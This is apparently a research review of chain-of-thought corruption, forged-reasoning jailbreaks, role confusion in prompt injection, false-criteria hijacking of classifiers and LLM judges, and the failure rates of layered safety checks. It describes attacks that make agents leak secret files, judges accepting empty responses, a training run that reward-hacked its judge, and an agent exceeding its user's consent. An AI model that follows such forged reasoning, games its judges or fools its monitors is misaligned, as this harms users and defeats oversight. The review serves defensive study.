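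Recovery depends more on the model that continues the chain than on the model that started it. When the researchers switched models partway through, QwQ-32B recovered in 97% of cases from chains begun by the 1.5B model, while the 1.5B model recovered in only 67% of cases from chains begun by QwQ-32B.

### The kind of error matters

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models partly worked school arithmetic problems and asked them to finish the solutions. They tested five kinds of disturbance, using 100 problems for each. The figures below show how many percentage points of accuracy were lost compared with a correct partial solution.

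| Disturbance | Average loss | Ministral 3B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong calculation | 18.0 | 58 | 7 |
| A switch of units, such as minutes to seconds | 8.6 | 33 | 8 |
| A false equation credited to the problem's author | 2.8 | 7 | 0 |
| Missing steps | 2.2 | 15 | 0 |
| Redundant steps | 0.4 | 6 | 0 |

In one problem, the supplied working incorrectly added 42 buttons to 14 to get 54. GPT-4o mini halved the 54 and answered 27 without flagging the error. Gemini 3 Flash labeled a similar error a typo and recalculated. Wrong calculations did not reduce the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash.

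Size helped most with arithmetic. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of about 0.19 in the share of accuracy that a model kept after a wrong calculation, compared with 0.065 for units and 0.03 or less for the other three. These slopes are approximate because Aravindan and Kejriwal had to guess the sizes of the closed models. The unit results are also uncertain because many questions never specified a unit, so an answer in seconds may have been correct. With 100 problems per condition, a difference of a few points for a single model could be chance.

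The false equation did little harm on average, but some of its effects were strange. In one problem about squats, Ministral 8B reinterpreted the question instead of adopting the false sum, and changed its answer from 45, which was correct, to 60.

Errors in a conclusion can be harder to resist. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, took chains that DeepSeek-R1 had written for long calculations and changed digits in the results, leaving the working alone. They then showed the question and the altered chain to five reasoning models, describing the chain as the model's previous thought. They scored each result as

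compromise rate = D / (2D − A)

where D is the number of changed digits and A is the number the model adopted. With one changed digit, a model that adopts it scores 1 / (2 − 1) = 1, and a model that resists scores 1 / 2 = 0.5.

On word problems, R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao all scored 1.00, o1 scored 0.67 and o3-mini scored 0.50. Telling the models outright that the earlier thinking was wrong lowered R1's score to 0.83 but left Kimi and Doubao at 1.00, and o3-mini got worse. Models sometimes wrote out correct steps and then gave the altered total. R1 often spent much less time reasoning than it did on the original question, as though a finished result needed only a brief check. o3-mini spent longer and resisted better. The models caught larger numerical discrepancies more easily.

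The altered chains also contained passages in which R1 had reflected on its own work. When Cui and colleagues deleted those passages from the chain for an addition problem, the compromise rate fell from 0.875 to 0.5, the score for full resistance. Perhaps R1 is less likely to check a chain that already appears to include a check. The evidence is very thin, because the experiment used only six word problems and R1 stopped without answering on half of them.

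### What could reconcile these results?

Yang and colleagues found much more failure than von Recum and colleagues did. The age of the models can't explain this, because both groups tested several of the same R1-Distill models, as well as EXAONE Deep 32B. Differences between the experiments probably matter more.

The first difference is where the fault was planted. Yang and colleagues put it at the very beginning, before the model had written anything, as did Peng and colleagues. In the more reassuring study, the model had already completed at least about a tenth of a correct chain, which often included a restatement of the question. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) inserted distracting reasoning at various points and also found the beginning critical. The researchers suspected that models need the restated question as an anchor, so they repeated the test with the first paragraph of the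 original chain left in place. They concluded that the restatement matters for recovery even though it adds no information.

In the reassuring study, adding "Wait" after the opening of an unrelated chain raised recovery on logic problems by 20.5 percentage points when the interruption came a tenth of the way in, but by less than 7 points near the end. Since recovery can't exceed 100%, the models must have averaged below 80% at the early position without the cue. Unrelated reasoning near the start was therefore a real weakness in both studies, although it isn't visible in the overall averages of one of them.

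Recovery also depends on how much reasoning is left after the fault, but having more left doesn't always help. A full misdirecting or incorrect thought ends with a finished answer, and the altered chains in Cui and colleagues' test ended with a wrong total, so a model could accept the conclusion without doing any more work. A short irrelevant fragment leaves the model nearly the whole chain to write, yet large models still followed it. Late interruptions left little room but usually did less harm, presumably because the model had already written most of the solution. More room to reason seems to help only when the model also has sound reasoning to return to.

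Recovery also depends on whether the model can verify the answer. The reassuring study kept only problems that all the models, including the 1.5B model, had already solved, so most of the models could probably have solved them again. This fits Jia and Mu's finding that errors spread more on tasks that are difficult for the model. On school arithmetic, 94.5% of Gemma-2-9B's continuations silently ignored the planted error and still reached the right answer, and only 1.6% corrected it openly.

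Silent recovery also occurs in reasoning models. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that R1 models gave correct final answers to 55–78% of altered school arithmetic problems while the error stayed in the chain. They openly corrected the error less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B backtracked and recovered in the chain in 42.7% of cases. An uncorrected error in the chain is therefore poor evidence that an attack has worked, at least in easy arithmetic.

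Size and training have mixed effects. Larger and newer models are clearly better at catching bad arithmetic, and switching to a stronger model rescued most damaged chains. But larger models were worse at abandoning short irrelevant thoughts and harmful requests planted in their reasoning. They may be better at continuing whatever text they are given, which would help when the chain is sound but hurt when it is hostile. Nobody has repeated the planted-thought test on a family of current models, so the pattern may no longer hold.

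Researchers also disagree about which experiment is realistic. Von Recum and colleagues argue that a chain whose opening the model didn't write resembles a prompt attack more than an ordinary reasoning error. This objection is fair if the question is how models cope with their own mistakes, but it carries less weight for open-weight models, where an attacker with prefill access can write such an opening.

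### Frontier models remain largely untested

Yang and colleagues couldn't plant thoughts in OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because neither company gave outsiders access to the chain. Later studies faced the same limit, so they gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash faulty arithmetic as a partial solution to complete, and gave o1 and o3-mini theirs in the prompt. For closed models that accept no prefill in their private reasoning, Wang and colleagues switched off the real reasoning and put an imitation thinking block in the visible answer.

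None of these experiments planted a fault in the private chain of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Fable 5.2. The models' developers could run this test because they control the software that assembles the chain. An outsider without prefill access would have to rely on role confusion.

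## Can outside text pass for the model's own reasoning?

An attacker who can't write in a model's chain of thought can still imitate it in a chat message or on a web page. In late 2025, this worked on every model Ye and colleagues tried. They reported that by June 2026, closed frontier models could mostly resist it. But the underlying weakness remains, since newer models still often mistake text from other sources for the user's instructions.

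### Why style can outweigh a label

Ye and colleagues claim that role confusion is normal, because models infer who is speaking more from how text sounds than from its label. They also claim that when a model mistakes a passage for its own reasoning, it acts on the conclusion without examining it, which is how it is meant to treat its real reasoning.

The first claim is surprising because a label is hard to forge and easy to read. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a network with only two layers could find the source of any passage by looking back to the last genuine marker and reading the role beside it. But training gives a model little reason to prefer this secure method until it meets text whose style and label conflict. In ordinary conversations, short instructions tend to come from the user and blocks of structured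 data from tools, so style and label nearly always agree, and a model that relied on style would make few mistakes.

A prompt injection is text of that kind. A model might resist it by recognising that it came from a web page, or by recognising a type of attack it met in training. Ye and colleagues argue that current models mostly rely on recognising familiar attacks, which would explain why they score almost perfectly on fixed benchmarks while human attackers who keep rewording their attempts get through nearly every time. They used fabricated reasoning to test this, since a model that recognised the passage as coming from outside should examine the reasoning and reject it.

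### How a role probe works

Ye and colleagues built "role probes" to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text. They placed each of 250 passages of ordinary web text, unchanged, under five labels: system, user, reasoning, answer and tool. They then ran the model on all 1,250 versions and recorded its hidden state at each token of the passage. A hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer of the network uses to represent a token in its context.

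They then trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the hidden state. For each role r, the classifier learns a list of weights, w_r, and a constant, b_r. The probability it gives to role r at token t, whose hidden state is h_t, is

P(r | h_t) = exp(w_r · h_t + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h_t + b_s)

where the sum runs over all five roles. P(reasoning | h_t) is the token's reasoning score, and the other roles have scores of the same kind.

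In real conversations, text labeled as reasoning also sounds like reasoning, so a classifier trained on them could learn the style and ignore the label. The researchers therefore used the same words under every label, so that the classifier had to learn from the label's effect on the hidden state. Answers also normally come after reasoning, so they added filler text to keep the classifier from using position as a clue.

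They then applied the probe to a conversation in which gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, advised a beginner on growing tomatoes. They tested the conversation with the correct labels, with no labels, and with all of it labelled as a user message.

| Style of the text | Score measured | Correct labels | No labels | All labelled as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
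| The user's questions | User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| The model's answers | Answer | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The reasoning score barely changed when the label was removed, so the style of the text must have much the same effect on the hidden state as the label does. In the third condition, the style and the label conflicted, and style had the stronger effect. The reasoning passages had a user score of only 2%, even though they were labeled as user text.

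Beyond the single chat about tomatoes, Ye and colleagues tested 200 conversations with four open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. When they put users' messages under the tool label, the average user score stayed between 76% and 88%, and the tool score never passed 20%. The models' answers kept an answer score of 85% to 98% under the same label. They did not test the reasoning role. In a later write-up, Ye and colleagues report that a linear probe could separate user text from answers in every model they tested, but could separate out reasoning less often. They describe gpt-oss-20b as especially good in this respect. The finding about reasoning, which matters most for self-checks, therefore has the narrowest support.

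The probe also relies on each role corresponding to a direction in the space of hidden states. A model could represent roles in a more complicated way that a linear classifier would miss. And because the five probabilities must add up to one, the probe can't indicate that a passage resembles none of the roles.

### Why an absurd excuse worked

In 2025, Kuo and colleagues had already used imitated safety reasoning against reasoning models in an attack called H-CoT.

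Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. They added fabricated reasoning to each request, concluding that the rules allowed it, and sent both in a single user message. Without the fabricated reasoning, even with standard jailbreaks, the models gave harmful answers to at most 4% of requests. With the fabricated reasoning, they gave harmful answers to about 60% on average. The two gpt-oss models and o4-mini exceeded 80%, while the three GPT-5 models ranged from 17% to 52%. Models from three Chinese companies (GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and MiniMax-M2) ranged from 74% to 92%. The researchers did not revise their attacks after a failure, so repeated attempts can't explain these rates.

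A high success rate could mean that the models took the passage for their own reasoning, or that they found its argument persuasive. To test the second explanation, Ye and colleagues replaced the plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as the colour of the user's shirt. The success rate was 60%, compared with 63% for plausible justifications. A model weighing an outsider's argument should have found the shirt much less convincing, so the quality of the argument can't explain the success.

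To test whether any passage ending in permission would work, however it was written, the researchers had a language model reword each forgery in ordinary prose, keeping its content but removing the characteristic style of the target model's reasoning. Average success fell from 61% to 10%, with a sharp drop in every model, so neither the passage's content nor the mere presence of extra text is enough to explain the original success rate. In a further test on gpt-oss-20b, changing only one feature of the style at a time left success rates of 26% to 58%, so no single feature accounted for the whole drop.

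The probe's scores link style to role. In gpt-oss-20b, the forged passages averaged a reasoning score of 79%, higher than the 68% for the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues suggest that the forgeries exaggerated the model's stylistic habits. Rewording the forgeries lowered their reasoning score to 29% and raised their user score to 63%, so the probe now mostly identified their true source.

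The same kind of text also worked from a web page. Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarise a page that contained a hidden instruction to upload a file of passwords and keys. The instruction alone succeeded at most 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Adding fabricated reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. In one transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands, and the agent correctly reasoned that uploading secrets wasn't allowed. It then accepted the fabricated conclusion that this case was an exception and sent the file.

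Some agents also save their reasoning and reread it later, which gives attackers another place to insert forged reasoning. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) reports that reworded forgeries in an agent's memory succeeded 98–100% of the time on GPT models such as GPT-4o but 44% on Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. It concludes that the threat grows as models improve, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and all three are now old. In Ye and colleagues' test, the GPT-5 models, which had extra safety training, resisted better than o4-mini.

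### Measured confusion and success

If role confusion explains these attacks, they should succeed more often when the model is more confused. Ye and colleagues pooled the 313 forgeries with their 313 reworded versions and grouped all 626 by reasoning score. The success rate rose from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest. The researchers took the scores before the model had written anything, so its compliance can't have caused the high scores.

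However, half of the sample consisted of attacks that the researchers had deliberately weakened. A score that only distinguished the original forgeries from the reworded ones would already produce much of the rise from 9% to 90%.

Their second test avoids this problem by hiding the same malicious command in web pages and varying only the words around it. They used 212 framings, some of which declared that the text came from the user, a tool or the model. They ran 1,000 trials on gpt-oss-20b and measured the command's user score. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% in the group with the highest. The command's wording can't explain this difference, because it was the same in every trial.

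Framings that mention a user might make better attacks for some other reason. Ye and colleagues checked this with a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). With the declared source held constant, the coefficient for the user score was 6.01 (standard error 1.30), so a rise of 10 percentage points in the score multiplied the odds by about e^0.601, or 1.8. The score therefore helped predict success even after accounting for the declared source.

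Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, looked for a similar pattern in two newer open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. They adapted the probe to measure how much injected text resembled the system role, and compared 2,000 attacks per model with 1,000 harmless inputs. The probe distinguished successful attacks from harmless inputs with scores of 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 for failed attacks. The role signal is therefore associated with success on these models too, though only slightly on Gemma. Measuring how far the model's attention shifted away from the user's task distinguished successful attacks better, with scores of 0.95 and 0.89. Role confusion may be one part of what happens when an injection works, or a less direct measure of it.

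### Does role confusion cause the compliance?

These correlations could mean that a reasoning-like style changes the role the model assigns to the text, and that this role leads the model to comply. But the style could also cause compliance in some other way and separately raise the reasoning score, in which case correcting the score would not stop the attack.

Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), tried to settle this on a single consumer graphics card. Mogford repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful prompts and got results in the same direction. Mogford then changed the model's hidden states without changing the text, because if role confusion causes compliance, artificially raising the reasoning score should make more attacks succeed.

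Mogford used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's hidden states as it runs, to raise the reasoning score of reworded forgeries to about 0.93. They still succeeded only 25% of the time, while the original forgeries succeeded 75% of the time at the same score. This is weaker evidence against the causal account than it first appeared, because the steering may have been too weak to affect any decision. In a control, Mogford steered along a direction that separated successful attacks from refused ones, which should have changed the outcome but hardly did.

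Mogford then replaced the hidden states of the forged passages with those of the reworded versions, and success fell from 75% to 25%. But a random disturbance of the same size reduced it just as much. Two other results also weighed against the causal account, but not conclusively. About 95% of the difference between the two versions' hidden states lay outside the directions the probe uses, and the reasoning score no longer predicted success within a single style. With 16 prompts, though, a moderate relationship would be easy to miss.

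In a reply under Mogford's post, Charles Ye agreed that the probe's directions measure role perception and are not its internal cause. The paper's claim, he wrote, is that role perception itself causes the model to comply. His argument resembles a method from economics called instrumental variables, in which researchers who can't control a suspected cause find something else that changes it. In the agent experiment, the framing changes the perceived role while the command stays the same. Any hidden third factor would have to respond to both genuine labels and false declarations and also drive compliance, and Ye argued that such a factor would be role perception or a part of it.

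The argument is reasonable for the agent experiment, but it makes the claim very broad. A false declaration might make the command look more like an instruction, whoever supposedly wrote it. If that also counts as role perception, it is hard to say what result would disprove the theory. The evidence for forged reasoning is weaker, as Ye acknowledged, because rewording a passage changes many things at once. The rewording may make the text sound less confident or change which points stand out, as well as making it less like the model's reasoning.

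Other experiments show that signals of this kind can affect behaviour, at least when the signal separates instructions from data. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found the direction in the hidden states of Qwen-2.5-7B that separates a command the user wants carried out from the same command quoted as material to summarise. They then took pairs of prompts that called for different tools and copied the value along this direction from one prompt to the other. In layers 8 to 16, this never changed which tool the model chose, although a classifier could already distinguish the two uses of the command there. In layers 18 to 22, it changed 82–98% of the choices, while copying the rest of the hidden state instead changed only 4–7%. In a separate test, pushing the hidden state away from "instruction" reduced attack success from 46% to 26% without lowering accuracy on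 ordinary tasks.

A signal can therefore be readable at one depth and affect behaviour only at another, so a failed edit doesn't prove that the signal is irrelevant. Successful edits are also hard to interpret. *Who is In Charge?*, which studied conflicts between system and user instructions, found that steering strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed to favour, and that even random directions increased compliance. A later experiment on gpt-oss-20b used random directions as a comparison and found that steering a hidden command towards the user role still raised its success rate. The experiment didn't cover the reasoning role, which still lacks a clean causal test.

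### Newer models are still confused about the user

According to Ye and colleagues, the closed frontier models that now resist forged reasoning seem to have learned to distrust passages that don't sound like their own thinking. The models are still judging by style, so a better imitation might fool them. The researchers also worry that this distrust makes the models trust their genuine reasoning less. Claude Opus 4.5 has only inconsistently spotted reasoning planted in its chain, which also suggests that this kind of recognition is unreliable.

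Edelman and colleagues tested newer models for a related mistake, mistaking text from a tool for a message from the user. Their attacks imitated both the way users write and the markers that separate messages, although imitation markers don't actually separate messages.

To separate mistaken identity from other kinds of failure, the researchers first measured how often each model carried out a malicious task when the user really did ask for it. They then hid the same request in a tool's output. These are the results for office tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test environment for agents:

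| Model | Complied when the user asked | Complied when a tool's output contained the request | Second rate as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 30% | 104% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 45% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 48% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 62% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66% | 43% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 22% | 63% |

Four of the six models were about as likely to follow a request from a tool as one from the user. Claude Opus 5 refused most of the malicious tasks, but about as often when the user asked, so it seems to have refused because of the task rather than its source. In a second test, where the hidden requests were as harmless as the user's own, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). Edelman and colleagues let the attacker insert any text without filtering, so an application that filters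 tool output might resist the attack better.

They also asked models directly who had sent a passage. Misleading style was enough to fool the models without false markers, and so were false markers placed around random text. Some models relied more on style and others more on structure. This complicates the claim that style determines the role a model assigns to text, since structure can mislead it too.

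The position of text also affects how models treat it. Ye and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b represented early text as system text whether or not it had that label. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, keeping the words fixed and changing only how each instruction was delivered. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72–95% of the replies that obeyed either. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or a place to save a file, the researchers put an operator's policy at the start of the conversation. For every model, the policy won less often from the real system role than from a user message with a plain-text label, by 6 to 49 percentage points. Yet the gpt-oss models usually followed the operator's instruction over a later one when they acted at all, so real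 roles can still affect which instruction a model follows. The study measured which instruction won, not which role the model perceived, and a model may identify an instruction's source correctly but still ignore that source's rank.

The mixture of cues also makes the weakness harder to train away. Edelman and colleagues trained a small model in stages that imitated the training of a chat assistant. At first it relied mainly on content to tell who was speaking. When they trained it to resist misleading content, it became more vulnerable to misleading structure. They then fine-tuned a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, to resist attacks based on content, and it remained vulnerable to false markers. A frontier model that has learned to reject text for not sounding like its own reasoning could also be vulnerable to false markers. However, the text in these tests imitated the user, and the tests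 did not measure whether false markers can make outside text pass for the model's reasoning.

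## Can an attacker change the standard the model judges by?

An attacker can change a model's verdict by supplying a false rule for the task the model already has, without imitating its reasoning or giving it a new task. *Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) used false rules to overturn most of the correct verdicts of small open-weight models. Models that grade or screen text in a separate call have a similar weakness, although the newest ones resist crude attempts well.

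### The right task with the wrong rule

Most of the prompt injections that researchers have studied try to replace the model's task. An assistant that should summarise an email sends the user's data to a stranger instead. Liu and colleagues call this goal hijacking. In what they call reasoning hijacking, the model keeps its task but carries it out by corrupted criteria. They set three conditions:

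- The explicit task instruction stays the same.
- No injected text directly commands a label or a change of task.
- The final label differs from the one the model gives without the attack.

In their example, a model that filters spam receives a spam email with no links. The email includes a supposed update to the rules, under which only emails with active links count as spam. The model looks for a link, finds none and lets the email through. It is still filtering spam, and it has applied the rule correctly, but the rule came from the spammer. Rechecking its work wouldn't help, because the email has no links. The model would catch the error only by checking where the rule came from.

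An attacker can change the standard because models often state criteria before they give a verdict, and the verdict then depends on those criteria wherever they came from. An operator who asks for spam detection seldom defines spam, so the model has to find a definition, and the email supplies one. Once the model restates that definition in its chain of thought, nothing in the wording shows that it came from the email and not the operator.

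A model can't ignore all the criteria it finds in the material it reads. If a user asks whether an invoice complies with an attached contract, the model has to use the contract's terms. It therefore has to work out which documents have authority over which questions, which is harder than spotting a command in a document that shouldn't contain one.

Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation but don't prove it. A model might also adopt a false rule without writing it down, as models often do with simple hints.

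### Testing false criteria on open models

Liu and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters (two Qwen3 models, Mistral 3.2, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss-20b). The models had to detect spam in 1,000 emails, toxicity in 1,000 Wikipedia comments and negative opinions in 2,000 film reviews. The hostile text appeared only in the item the model had to judge. It combined false criteria with fabricated reasoning that applied them.

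They counted only verdicts that were correct before the attack:

attack success rate = (correct verdicts that the attack makes wrong) / (verdicts correct without the attack)

Suppose a filter labels 900 of 1,000 emails correctly, and the attack makes 810 of those labels wrong. The success rate is 810/900, or 90%, because the 100 emails that the filter already got wrong don't count. The rate includes both legitimate mail that the filter now blocks and spam that it now lets through.

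These results are for Qwen3-4B, the smallest model. The second figure in each cell is the rate when the operator's prompt included a warning that the input might contain malicious instructions.

| Attack | Spam | Toxic comments | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| False criteria with fabricated reasoning | 92.7% → 86.9% | 89.9% → 85.4% | 78.2% → 77.4% |
| False criteria alone | 59.2% → 48.9% | 61.6% → 56.9% | 35.3% → 39.6% |
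| A conventional injection combining several techniques | 100% → 64.2% | 55.2% → 7.5% | 13.8% → 1.8% |
| A longer injection that leads up to its command gradually | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

The warning was much more effective against the conventional injection than against false criteria, presumably because it told the model to look out for instructions and a false criterion doesn't look like one. But the gradual injection, which is also meant to replace the task, succeeded every time. It was therefore a stronger attack on this model than false criteria, although it needed twice as much text. On Gemma-3-27B, the gradual injection was less reliable, and its success rate fell to 45.6% on film reviews with the warning. False criteria with reasoning stayed above 93% on every task and with every prompt-based defence.

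Much of the effect came from the fabricated reasoning. Without it, the attack's success rate on spam fell from 92.7% to 59.2%. Role confusion may explain part of that difference, since the fabricated passage resembled a model's own deliberation. The passage also doesn't fit the second condition well, because it ended in a verdict and so offered more than a criterion, though it didn't command a label. The figures without the fabricated reasoning are therefore a better measure of how readily a model adopts an attacker's standard.

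The researchers checked that the model was still following its operator by adding instructions, such as answering in a particular data format. Gemma followed the formatting instruction 98% of the time under the false-criteria attack, but no more than 49% under any conventional injection. A defence that looks for a model abandoning its task would therefore have had little to detect in the false-criteria attack.

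Liu and colleagues also tried two defences that train models to disregard instructions in data, StruQ and SecAlign. On spam, false criteria still succeeded 58.9% of the time against StruQ and 55.3% against SecAlign. They call this a fundamental blind spot, which seems too strong for SecAlign, because the same attack succeeded against it only 15.2% of the time on toxic comments and 22.8% on film reviews.

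Models were more vulnerable on tasks they normally did well, with a correlation of 0.62 between accuracy and attack success across the 15 combinations of model and task. The researchers suspect that models handle easy classification with shallow cues, which a false rule can replace with another shallow cue. Jia and Mu found the opposite pattern for planted reasoning errors, which did more damage on difficult tasks. The two results are compatible because a model that is good at arithmetic can recompute a wrong sum, but skill at spotting spam doesn't let it work out what its operator means by spam.

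### When the check is a separate call

Developers often run a check as a separate call to a model, usually called a judge, which may grade an answer, screen an input or approve an action. The judge has its own instructions and takes no part in the original task, but it must read the text it is judging, and whoever wrote that text may want a particular verdict.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem when a training run collapsed. They rewarded a model whenever a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, decided that the model's response matched a reference answer. The model stopped solving problems and produced only stock phrases for introducing a solution, because the judge kept accepting them.

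The researchers then gave ten empty responses, some of them a single punctuation mark, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude Sonnet 4 12.4% and o1 6.0%. Some individual rates were much higher. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted one empty response on 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

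The responses contained no argument, so persuasion can't explain these results. The judges were given the correct answer and still accepted text that only looked like the start of a solution. Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts didn't reliably help. It lowered the average rate of false acceptance for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raised it for the 7B version from 12.6% to 40.4%. Retraining the 7B model with 20,000 examples of empty openings reduced the rate to 0.1%.

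Judges can also rely too heavily on an agent's account of its own work. *Gaming the Judge* kept the agents' actions and screenshots fixed and changed only their written reasoning. In one case, an agent had to book a trip from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly called this a failure, but called it a success when the reasoning was changed to say the date was right.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) covers nine judges and 800 recorded attempts at web tasks. Invented progress raised the rate at which GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V approved failed attempts by 20 to 30 percentage points, while a more confident tone alone typically added 5 to 10.

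Some of the rewritten reasoning redefined the task so that partial work seemed to complete it, much like Liu and colleagues' false criteria. In the verdicts that changed, judges sometimes rewarded effort or intent when the user had asked for a specific result. Warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of invented progress from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. But the measures that made judges harder to fool also made them reject more genuine successes, so the judges may have become stricter without getting better at distinguishing success from failure.

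How the operator words the standard also affects how often attacks succeed. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), the same attack on Mistral-7B succeeded 37.5% of the time with one judging prompt and 96.25% with another. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison in which attacks through the judge's system prompt beat attacks through the submitted text by 15 percentage points on average, though an outsider can usually reach only the submitted text.

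### Do these results apply to frontier models?

Older commercial judges were fairly easy to sway. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 25.3% to 45.7% for injections against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) found much lower rates on recent models. Each judge was told to choose the better of two answers and to ignore claims about grading. The worse answer carried a note claiming that someone had already verified it.

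The note overturned 0.4% of correct verdicts by Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, 1.1% by GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and 2.3% by both Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 without reasoning. It overturned 77.3% of those by Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% with the note, apparently because it treated the note as a sign of a bad answer. A result from a 4-billion-parameter model can thus overstate the risk to a frontier model more than thirtyfold, at least for a fixed and fairly blatant attack.

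Attackers can also change verdicts without giving the judge an order or stating a false rule. Adding fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for every text-generating judge in that part of the study, including Opus 5.5 with reasoning. One version of this test, based on quotations, is unreliable because the rewriting usually altered the answer's substance too. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone changed between 58% and 91% of verdicts. Both changes affect what the judge counts as a good answer, so a judge that ignores commands may still apply a distorted standard.

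Subramanian also tested 14 "decision models", which return probabilities after a single forward pass and write no reasoning. The verification note overturned between 0% and 49% of their correct verdicts, depending on the model. This kind of influence evidently doesn't require written criteria.

Liu and colleagues tested no frontier model, so their 92.7% rate is a poor guide to how often a false rule would work on Opus 5.5 or GPT-5.6. The rate for those two models is probably much lower, given how well they handled the note, but the results for citations and tone are a reason to doubt that it is close to zero.

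### Does a second check add independent protection?

A developer who doubts one check can add another. If the first misses a share m₁ of dangerous cases, the second misses a share m₂, and their errors are independent, a share m₁ × m₂ gets past both. Two checks that each miss 10% would then together miss only 1%.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether different checks miss actions independently, using 560 agent actions that should be blocked. Two model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%. When one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time. A set of 174 fixed text patterns missed more on its own (13.4%), but the patterns and a judge both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

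Yang converts these figures into an equivalent number of independent checks:

n = ln(P_joint) / ln(g)

Here P_joint is the share that both checks miss, and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For the two judges, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of an independent check. For the patterns and a judge, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or about 0.119, and n is ln 0.013 / ln 0.119, or about 2, so the patterns added about one full independent check.

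Yang estimates that 32% to 62% of the overlap between judges, depending on the method, arose because some actions were hard for any model to assess. The study also didn't test an adaptive attacker. Someone who knows the patterns can write a command that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the patterns missed 52.9% of a set of actions from outside their usual domain.

Yang's judges were different models, and a second call to the same model probably adds less. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of two calls to the same small model had a correlation of about 0.91, compared with 0.59 for calls to different models. Those were estimation questions with no attacker, so the figures only suggest what would happen with hostile text. Using a different model doesn't fully solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*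 (2025) found that models from the same developer make especially similar errors, and so do more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more alike as their capability rises.

Even two fully independent checks would do little against an attack as effective as the one on Qwen3-4B. If each check failed 92.7% of the time, both would fail in 86% of cases.

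A fresh call does help reduce one bias. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models judge an action more leniently when it appears earlier in the conversation as their own. The researchers collected code patches in which a model had followed hostile comments hidden in a repository, then asked the same model to review them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch in the original conversation as in a new one. Telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference, so the bias came from the patch's place in the conversation. Allowing more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias.

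A new conversation removes that bias, but a reviewer that reads the same hostile text can still encounter the same false rule. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that avoids much of this text. Claude Code is a coding agent, and in auto mode a separate model decides whether to allow its riskier actions. That model reads the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might sway it toward a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, where most injections arrive.

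The check missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it could take a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. The model had adopted too loose a standard of consent by itself, with no attacker supplying a false rule. Anthropic found no prompt change that fixed this without unacceptable drawbacks.

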